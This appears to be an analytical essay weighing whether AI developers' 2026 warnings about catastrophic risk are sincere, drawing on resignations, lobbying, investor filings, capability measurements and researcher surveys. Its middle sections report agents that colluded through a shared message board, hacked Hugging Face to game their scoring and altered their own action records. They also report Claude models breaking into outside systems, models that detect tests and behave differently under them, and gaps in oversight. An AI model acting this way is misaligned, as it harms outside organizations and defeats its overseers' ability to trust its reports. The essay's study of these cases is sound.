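Some of the leaders Lovely discussed have since changed their tone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that in September 2026 Huang openly invoked the arrival of AGI, a claim about capability rather than danger. By then, Meta had promised to stop or slow down if its systems became too risky to control. But when Amodei called for a slowdown, *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Agree With Anthropic Boss* (James, 2026) reports, the two rival chief executives who quickly agreed were Altman and Musk. Both had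 been warning about extinction since before OpenAI existed.

### The Coxon resignation

Coxon was a 27-year-old researcher in pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, when it learns from a huge amount of text. He announced his resignation on September 8, 2026, in seven posts on X. He said the safety work at OpenAI and Anthropic was inadequate given the pressure to race, though Stanciuc points out that he did not call it fake. He also said private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems, and in one post he suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary.

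Coxon also wrote that people who build AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a "marketing stunt". He was answering skeptics who already suspected it was one, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes. His denial is almost no evidence, because someone taking part in a stunt would deny it too.

What Coxon gave up is much better evidence of what he believes. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported for Axios that he had left without his Anthropic equity. Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, reports that employees have to stay for six months before any equity vests, or becomes theirs to keep, and that Coxon left after four. He could have waited two months and posted the same warning. He also said he was leaving the industry, which means giving up some of the best-paid work in the world.

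Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI. If warnings hurt AI companies, his post put the value of those shares at risk too. If warnings help the companies, as critics claim, the post may have made him richer. But he didn't need to resign from Anthropic to profit from his OpenAI shares, so the shares don't explain why he left.

Other researchers had already made sacrifices by leaving AI companies. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep the equity, but his decision is equally strong evidence of his beliefs because he made it expecting to lose the money. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI the same year, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a public warning in February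 2026.

Coxon told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic sacrifice safety to compete, and that he was worried about the industry's direction. An insincere whistleblower would probably have claimed to have seen something worse, so the admission makes him more credible. It also means that outsiders can learn little about Anthropic's safety practices from his resignation.

Critics questioned Coxon's experience. In a reply that Osterhout reproduces, the political scientist Ian Bremmer was surprised that Coxon could reach "such a definitive conclusion after six weeks on the job". Reports conflict on how long Coxon spent at Anthropic. Paddo gives four months but also cites a report that Coxon joined in July, which would make it ten weeks at most. On any of these figures he was new there, and he did not work on safety. But he had spent most of the previous three years at OpenAI, so Bremmer's remark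 is misleading about how much of the industry Coxon had seen.

### How Anthropic's staff and chief executive responded

Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon the next day, which turned one person's complaint into something closer to an admission. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Paddo argues that this agreement is why Coxon's post reached 169 million views, compared with 6 million for Leike's.

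Hubinger's statement is good evidence that he believes what he said. A company preparing to sell shares seems unlikely to gain from its head of alignment research announcing that it had no plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Hubinger was also writing in 2019, before Anthropic existed, about how AI systems might acquire dangerous goals. But he probably risked less than an employee of an ordinary company would, since Anthropic's leaders say similar things and he still works there.

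Several colleagues agree, which shows that the belief is common at Anthropic, but they may have picked it up from one another. Paddo, who takes the warning seriously, calls Hubinger's figure "a belief, not a measurement".

Anthropic's official statement to CBS was much blander and mentioned "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". On September 12, Amodei's essay calling for AI companies to slow down came out. The next day, according to paddo, he told CNN that he and Coxon agreed on far more than they disagreed on.

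Coxon and Amodei agree more about the danger than about how to respond. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Paddo concludes that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". That is a little harsh, because Amodei also committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with the kind of access employees have, whether or not its competitors did the same. The evaluators could find and report something embarrassing, so a company whose warnings were only marketing would have reason to keep them out. But Anthropic can easily afford them. Amodei also says that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so he wasn't offering to give up Anthropic's lead.

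A coordinated slowdown could protect Anthropic, since slowing down is most attractive to whoever is ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. The company had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

### Suspicions about the publicity

Skeptics noticed that the Wall Street Journal published an exclusive interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post, and that three accounts focused on AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) describes what looks like a "coordinated effort" by people in a group of futurist movements, including effective altruism, to publicize the resignation. Goertzel had similar suspicions about Coxon's network.

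Coxon evidently planned the publicity, but planning is weak evidence of insincerity. Someone who thought everyone might die within a few years would want as many people as possible to hear about it and would have good reason to call a newspaper first. As paddo says, people who leave with a message usually do this. If activists helped Coxon, that would suggest the campaign belonged to them and not to Anthropic, which he was accusing of gambling with people's lives.

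### Lobbying and weakened promises

The companies' lobbying is harder to reconcile with their warnings. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate to require licenses for powerful AI. The next year OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write and follow safety plans. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

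OpenAI said that it wanted federal rules instead of a different law in every state. Someone who fears AI can honestly think that a particular bill is bad, but that explanation becomes less convincing as the number of opposed bills grows. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said in September 2026 that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. He also accused technology companies in general of paying lobbyists to do the opposite of what they say in public. Bores isn't neutral, since a political group that Brockman helped to fund had campaigned against him. But the lobbying he describes is public conduct, and whether it happened doesn't depend on his opinion of the people responsible.

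Opposition to SB 1047 also counts against the regulatory-capture explanation. The bill applied only to very expensive models, so it would have burdened the largest developers but not most start-ups. OpenAI, Google and Meta seem mostly to have wanted fewer rules, whereas a company that was frightening legislators to get rules might have asked for narrower or different ones.

Anthropic's record is better but mixed. It asked for changes that weakened SB 1047, then said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk, whose company the bill would also have covered, supported it. In 2026, a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that it was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also greatly appreciates some things the company has done, sometimes at substantial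 sacrifice.

The companies have also weakened some of their promises. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team doing this research less than a year later, and former staff told reporters the team had never received anything like that share. In 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. In early 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more capable models whenever it couldn't guarantee adequate safety measures in advance.

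These changes show that concern about safety tends to give way when it threatens a company's position, as one would expect from mixed motives. They don't show that the companies' leaders think AI is safe. A company could weaken its promises because it believes someone worse would otherwise overtake it, though Coxon, who had worked at two of the companies, thought that "excessive paranoia" about competitors was helping to justify going faster.

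Some conduct suggests that developers do believe their claims. OpenAI paused part of its development of new models after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Pausing is expensive for a company in a race. But a lawyer would also have advised it, so it isn't clear how much of the decision came from fear of AI and how much from fear of being sued.

### Warnings to investors

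Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public when the warnings of September 2026 came out, and several critics, including Benthall, found the timing suspicious. OpenAI's warnings also coincided with a product launch. Three days after the company released its GPT-6 Astra model, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep going at maximum speed for much longer.

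This timing fits a sales pitch, but the warnings also came soon after AI agents had broken into real companies' computers, which is when sincerely worried people would speak up. The leading companies launch products and raise money so often that almost any warning will come shortly before or after a launch or a funding round.

Statements to investors may be more informative because they have legal consequences. In October 2026 Anthropic filed its registration statement, which a company must submit to US regulators before selling shares to the public. If such a document is false or misleading about something important, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. As the nonprofits point out in their lawsuit, Anthropic has told investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

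A company's warnings to investors that AI could cause a catastrophe are good evidence that its lawyers consider the danger worth mentioning, but only modest evidence of what its leaders believe. The law punishes companies much more for leaving out a risk than for including one that never comes about. Lawyers therefore tend to list every danger they can think of, and an executive who privately considered a catastrophe absurd might still sign the document.

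Capability claims in documents for investors deserve more trust than claims an executive makes on a podcast, where exaggerating carries much less risk. A company that tells investors its systems can do something they can't might have to compensate those investors if its share price falls.

### Who probably means it

The evidence of sincerity is strongest for researchers like Coxon and Kokotajlo, who gave up money or expected to, and for Hubinger, who held his views before Anthropic could pay him for them. All three could be pretending, but anyone who argues this would have to explain why they would do so for so little reward.

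Amodei probably believes that AI could be catastrophic. He worked on its risks long before he ran a company, and accounts of what executives say in private support this reading. It is much less clear how much of Anthropic's success he would give up to reduce the danger. Musk also seems to believe his own warnings, since he gave them before he had an AI company and later supported a law that would have bound it, but he is still building AI as fast as he can.

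Altman is the hardest to judge. He may well have been afraid of AI in 2015, but his public statements since then have suited OpenAI's needs so closely that they are a poor guide to what he thinks. The available evidence doesn't settle whether he is sincere each time or doesn't care if what he says is true. It would be a mistake to treat either his warnings or his reassurances as important evidence about AI.

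Even the most sincere of these people could be wrong. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, considers Coxon's prediction preposterous but doesn't accuse him of lying. Hamiel thinks that people get drawn into believing in extinction at companies where everyone around them talks about it. This could plausibly explain how a false belief spreads among honest and intelligent people, including those who gave up equity. But explaining why people believe something doesn't show that it is false, and these people have worked with systems that Hamiel has never seen.

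Developers' observations are more useful to outsiders than the strength of their feelings. Coxon told Axios that models now detect when someone is testing them and take it into account in their answers, and that this had become a routine part of his work. Other researchers can check his claim about models with their own tests, whatever they think of him.

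## What tests and incidents show about AI systems

Outsiders can check many claims about AI besides Coxon's remark about testing. Anyone with an account can test a released model, and the company selling it has little control over what they find. But outsiders need the company's permission to test an unreleased model or to read the records of what models did during training. Forecasts about systems that nobody has built are even harder to check because there is nothing to test.

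Developers have sometimes held back a model because they thought it was dangerous. Enough time has passed since two such cases, seven years apart, to compare the developers' warnings with what happened.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. At first the company published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate spam and abusive posts. Amodei, then at OpenAI, co-wrote the paper describing the model.

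OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 over the next few months and the full model in November. By then two recent graduates had trained a copy and put it online. When it released the full model, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The flood of machine-written fake news that some people had expected didn't come.

Critics can fairly call this a false alarm. If Goldman is right that track records are good evidence, it is also a reason to give less weight to later warnings that rest only on OpenAI's word. But it is weak evidence that OpenAI was pretending. The company had no product to sell yet, though it set up a for-profit arm the following month to attract investors. It also described the staged release as an experiment in publishing such research responsibly.

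GPT-2 wrote too badly to be much use to a propagandist, but models now write far better, so the false alarm about GPT-2 does not show that later models are harmless. People learned that the fear was exaggerated because OpenAI eventually released the model. Releasing a model would be a reckless way to check a warning about irreversible harm.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, including every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic limited access to the model to a group of large companies and organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had models as good at finding them.

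Many people saw the warnings as a sales pitch. Emily Bender told the BBC that warnings of this kind were "just part of this pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). Altman, whose company had once held back GPT-2, called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". The security company AISLE showed the code behind some of the flaws Anthropic had publicized to small, freely available models, which spotted many of the same problems. That is a good reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, although it is much easier to find a flaw in code that somebody has already picked out than to find it among millions of lines.

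Bender's complaint was reasonable at first, because Anthropic kept most of the flaws secret until someone could fix them. But outsiders soon had ways to check. The UK government's AI Security Institute had Mythos Preview try to take over a simulated company network in a 32-step attack, and it succeeded in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed the attack. The institute cautioned that its simulation had no active defenders. Mozilla said that one new version of its Firefox browser fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

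OpenAI was also cautious about releasing Astra a few months later, which makes it hard to argue that Anthropic's worry was only marketing. Altman could still be right about the presentation, since a restricted release makes a product sound impressive. Amodei counts holding back Mythos among the things Anthropic has done for safety at great commercial cost. Mowshowitz agrees that they were costly but thinks that in several cases the company had to do them for other legitimate reasons.

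Both warnings brought publicity, so publicity can't explain why one held up better than the other. OpenAI's 2019 warning about GPT-2 was a forecast of what strangers would do with the model. Anthropic's warning about Mythos included a claim that the model had already found flaws in software, which the people who maintained the software could check. Someone who dismissed Mythos because GPT-2 had turned out to be harmless would have been wrong about Mythos's abilities.

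The confirmed results support the argument that people could use capable systems to do harm, since finding flaws takes the same skill whether the aim is to fix them or exploit them. They don't show that a model would attack anyone without being asked.

### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures their abilities in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, at which the model should succeed half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon might finish a four-hour task in ten minutes, or fail it.

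In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean roughly tenfold growth in a year. This is good evidence that much more capable AI is likely, and it doesn't depend on any executive's opinion.

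The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But if METR's estimates of human times are all off by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into about 12 or 62.

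Models also do worse when a task requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies improve models partly by rewarding correct answers, which is easier in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, than in choosing a research direction. Models may therefore be improving more slowly at running a laboratory or a government than their progress on checkable tasks suggests.

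Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that real work is much messier than METR's tasks. Naam compares extrapolations from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to forecasts that treat the chart as a measure of what AI can do in an ordinary workplace. But it relies on developers' reports about themselves, so a skeptic who uses it has to trust those reports. That seems reasonable here, because a company trying to exaggerate its products would have published longer horizons.

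### The break-in at Hugging Face

METR's measurements cover only what AI systems can do. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is also evidence about what they try to do. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when hundreds of them attacked the company. OpenAI later invited two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they learned from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

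OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board. Faults in the test had made many of their tasks impossible to complete by the permitted method, and the agents with those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face, apparently mainly to find out how the scoring worked. The agents recognized that this was outside their assignment, but more than 90 percent of those already active on the message board quickly joined in. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the others.

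Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents were attacking Hugging Face. At least a fifth of the agents showed interest in altering the records of what they had done, and about 7 percent did so on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scoring, not people.

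The incident strongly supports the argument that developers can't reliably give AI systems the goals they want. The agents were instructed to use only one method, and they put enormous effort into getting around this restriction. The incident also gives some support to the argument that a system with a wrong goal would acquire resources and conceal what it was doing. Passing a test is a modest goal, yet agents pursuing it broke into a company and practiced falsifying their records.

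Some features of the test make the behavior less surprising. Its designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the targets were impossible to break into as instructed, which encourages cheating. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had sometimes included working with other agents, so they may have taken messages from one another as orders. These explanations make it less likely that the agents wanted power for its own sake, but the argument about wrong goals doesn't depend on that, because it concerns systems that would seek power as a means to something else.

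### From current systems to extinction

None of this shows that AI could kill everyone. The agents had hundreds of participants and days to work, but by July 13 they still hadn't found the general method they were seeking for beating the test. Hugging Face then cut off their access. The catastrophe Hubinger fears would require systems that could overcome everyone trying to stop them, and no experiment on existing models can establish whether such systems are coming. The incident also doesn't support the claim that some mistakes couldn't be undone, because people were able to stop it.

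One possible route to superintelligence is AI that speeds up AI research, including the research that produces its own successors. METR studied this at Anthropic in October and found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there, according to Newsroom America. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Faster research would bring superintelligence sooner if current methods can produce it, but it doesn't show that they can.

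Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also assessed whether the company's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals it didn't intend. Anthropic rated that risk low, up from very low in February. In October, METR gave its opinion in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because Anthropic's models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because the company's training or safeguards had made them safe. This reassurance will weaken as models improve, and METR's measurements suggest they are improving quickly.

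The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. These doubts are consistent with judging the risk to be low, just as a doctor can think a lump is probably harmless and still say the examination was too superficial to be sure.

Better tests would help, but researchers don't yet know how to design them. A model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may do this more often than it believes. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that good scores on a developer's alignment tests are hard to interpret, because training may just have taught the model to do well on them. Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, thinks companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify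 or disprove.

### What developers control

Outside evaluators let the public rely less on what a developer says, but the evaluators often rely on the developer too, to widely varying degrees.

| Evidence from 2026 | Who gathered it | What the developer controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons of public models | METR | Very little, since METR could test models already on sale |
| Hugging Face investigation | METR and Redwood Research | The dates covered, the data supplied, and removal of non-public information |
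| October review of misalignment risk | METR | The only document the reviewers used, and whether they could publish |
| Study of AI research at Anthropic | METR | Removal of non-public information, including most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the evaluators' main conclusions about risk, but readers can't see most of the evidence that persuaded them. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone who fears a race, but a company with something to hide could give the same reason. METR could at least disclose that the removed material mattered, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust.

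Anthropic could have blocked publication of the October review, but it removed nothing. The reviewers saw examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report, and these led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for outside review, even when the developer sets the terms.

OpenAI placed tighter limits on the Hugging Face investigation. The agreed questions did not cover how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. These omitted questions matter most to the case for AI risk. The investigators also couldn't run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes it as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release, so outsiders couldn't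 have tested it beforehand either.

On the forum LessWrong, one reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* praised the investigators but refused to call their work independent, since OpenAI could remove material and decide whether to invite them back. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, acknowledge this pressure. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI. They say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI did let them return twice, and gave them much more data when they pointed out gaps.

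The investigators had to trust an AI system as well, because the records were so long that they used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to read most of them. About 5 percent of the agents they were investigating were copies of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. Wijk and colleagues found no case of it lying but couldn't rule this out. They suspected its summaries were, if anything, too charitable to the agents, although it may also have made the agents seem more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

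Some critics doubt METR's independence more generally. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* METR has said that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties like these could not legally audit a company, and that Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. This is a strong objection to treating METR as a regulator, but a weaker reason to reject its findings, especially those unwelcome to the companies.

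Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outside scientists would still have to trust that METR isn't lying, but they could judge whether it had interpreted the evidence correctly. The time-horizon work comes closest to this, which is why ErnestScribbler could redo part of the analysis.

### Disclosures that embarrass and disclosures that flatter

When outsiders can't check a developer's report, they can still ask whether the developer would have wanted to make it. A company might well exaggerate how good its model is at hacking, but it has much less reason to invent a story about its own carelessness.

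Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build biological weapons. In its August report, the company disclosed that these filters hadn't run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Nobody would buy a product because of such an embarrassing disclosure, so the sales-pitch explanation doesn't fit. Anthropic also disclosed that agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring or restrictions, one of several admissions Mowshowitz covers in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

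Other disclosures embarrass the company but also make its product look capable. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack shows that the company lost control of its agents without noticing, and that hundreds of them could organize themselves and break into a technology company. A critic can reasonably suspect that the agents' abilities appealed to investors. But this suspicion matters less than it would for an unsupported claim, because Hugging Face had its own evidence of the attack and Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' records.

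Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on July 30. Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during hacking tests. A configuration error had connected the models to the internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, reports that one model got into a working database and another scanned about 9,000 targets. The company later concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. This supports the argument that developers struggle to control their systems' goals, but less strongly than the Hugging Face attack does, because the models had been told their targets were simulated.

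A company can also interpret an embarrassing fact in its own favor. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that the configuration error explained the incidents better than "misaligned goals" did. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes them both to poor security and to models that reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The letter made AI sound safer than this later explanation did, which fits a company that wanted to avoid blame and is the opposite of what one would expect from a company using fear to sell its products.

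The UK's AI Security Institute, which is not a developer and had no model to sell, reported on August 4 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so a configuration error can't explain what happened.

Even a frank admission can't show that a company has found everything. Anthropic began searching its records only on July 23, two days after OpenAI first disclosed its own incident. It searched about 141,000 records and missed a fourth break-in, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company came across the missing records in August while collecting material to share with METR. It then searched about 481 million records, chosen more widely, and found nothing else as serious.

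## What surveys and experiments show about hype and warnings

The leaders of AI companies have a lot to gain or lose from what the public believes about AI. Most AI researchers have less at stake, although they still need grants and jobs, so their opinions are a useful check on whether worry about AI is mainly something the companies promote.

### What AI researchers expect

Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey of AI experts, ran a larger one in 2023. Her team asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the 1,321 researchers who answered this question gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high figures.

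According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Grace's team invited about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. If skeptics were more likely than worried researchers to decline, the survey's estimates are too high. In the most extreme case, where everyone who didn't take part would have answered zero, the median would be zero and the mean about 2 percent, which would still be a very high risk for an industry to impose on everyone.

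The answers also depend on the wording. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, gives an example from the same survey. The median researcher expected a 50 percent chance by 2047 of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning roughly AI that can do human jobs at least as well as people. For "full automation of labor", the median date differed by more than 69 years. People with settled forecasts would not answer such similar questions so differently. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the one researchers gave in 2022, so an answer from 2023 is a poor guide to what they think now.

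In the summer of 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had recently posted AI papers online (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). The response rate was 7.6 percent, and the team analyzed 4,260 responses. One question, which didn't require a forecast, was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3 percent of researchers named existential risk. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and lost jobs all came up more often, as did hype, which 5 percent named.

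O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the focus on speculative dangers, but it doesn't conflict with Grace's result. Someone who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction could easily worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading. Another 4 percent of researchers named alignment and control, and some of those who named malicious use may have been thinking of engineered pandemics. The survey is good evidence that extinction isn't most researchers' main worry, but it doesn't measure how likely they think extinction is. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team likewise values the answers as a guide to researchers' concerns, not for their predictive power.

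These surveys are now quite old, as is the early 2025 AAAI survey in which most respondents doubted that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Some participants have probably changed their minds.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures from a panel of 272 experts in late 2025. The panel's average estimate was a 21.5 percent chance that dangerous AI capabilities will cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carry on as usual, and 12 percent if they take cost-effective precautions. These numbers sound much worse than Grace's, but a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or just $100 billion in financial losses. A cyberattack on a few large banks might do that much damage without bringing humanity any closer to extinction. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments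 with stricter definitions, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent for 2030.

In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. A researcher could favor this while thinking extinction very unlikely, so the result can't replace Grace's. But it suggests that unease has spread well beyond safety campaigners.

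### Researchers inside and outside the companies

O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at companies were more likely than those at universities to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Company researchers were also more likely to name hype as their main worry, at 7 percent compared with 4 percent. If people warn about AI because they profit from it, company researchers should sound more alarmed, and these findings are closer to the opposite. The survey team doesn't report a gap between the two groups on existential risk.

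This counts against the idea that working in industry makes people exaggerate the danger. It fits a more familiar bias, in which people play down the risks of what their employer sells. But "firms" includes many kinds of companies, and critics direct the sales-pitch argument mainly at the few that need to raise enormous sums.

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The group included seven who worked at leading AI companies, four who used to, and nine academics. Twenty of the 25 considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to that automation, while academics more often expected major obstacles.

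Financial interest could explain this gap. Some of the more skeptical participants said companies have an incentive to over-promise because they depend on investors. Others said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies, and one said that people inside the companies had watched objections to rapid progress turn out to be wrong. Academics have incentives too. A PhD student told the interviewers that anyone who raises these ideas at a university risks looking like "a bit of a crackpot".

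Former employees could help to separate these explanations, because they have worked inside a company but no longer draw a salary from it. Only four were interviewed, and their views on the path to automated research were mixed. Former employees may also still own shares, as Coxon does in OpenAI. Ten of the 25 participants came through professional contacts or recommendations, so the interviews are more useful for finding possible reasons for the gap than for measuring it. The gap also mostly concerns what AI will be able to do, and a company researcher who expects AI to automate research soon isn't necessarily more frightened of it than a professor who doesn't.

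### What agreement among researchers can show

Surveys show that many people with no AI product to sell take the possibility of extinction seriously. That makes the worry hard to dismiss as just marketing, but it isn't strong evidence that the worry is correct. As Goldman's example of the guru illustrates, agreement adds little evidence when people get their opinions from one another, and AI researchers read many of the same papers and books.

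Saeri and colleagues used a Delphi study, which makes this problem worse in one way. Their experts answered in three rounds, saw each other's anonymous ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. This helps clear up misunderstandings, and anonymity makes people less likely to defer to someone famous. But the final ratings can't count as 272 independent opinions, because the experts could be swayed by each other's answers.

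Researchers also have no track record of predicting AGI, because it hasn't happened yet, and many have no special knowledge of the danger. O'Donovan and colleagues' survey included specialists in computer vision and scientists who use AI in other fields. Someone can be very good at getting a computer to recognize tumors without having thought much about whether an AI system would resist shutdown.

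Opinions about the danger seem to depend heavily on opinions about capability. About half of the researchers in the London survey thought AGI was inevitable. They were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5 percent compared with 1 percent) and less likely to name hype (2 percent compared with 10 percent). Bender and Hubinger disagree in much the same way, so counting the researchers on each side won't settle which of them is right about AI. A median of 5 percent shows at most that a typical respondent in 2023 wasn't willing to rule out extinction.

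### The distraction claim

The distraction claim, which Lennard and other critics make, doesn't depend on whether the danger is real. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this claim as an argument with two premises:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment in AI, it lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, it lets companies focus public discussion on future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate on future AI in their legislation.
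2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So talk of existential risk distracts from those harms.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, reaching $25.2 billion. But they see no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase, and think it more likely that ChatGPT both attracted the money and made people worry. They add that some of the extra investment could go toward fixing current problems.

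They have a strong reply on the second effect, pointing out that executives in many industries dominate policy discussions, and that tobacco and energy executives did so while downplaying risks. Executives probably get a hearing because they have money and power, whatever they say about extinction.

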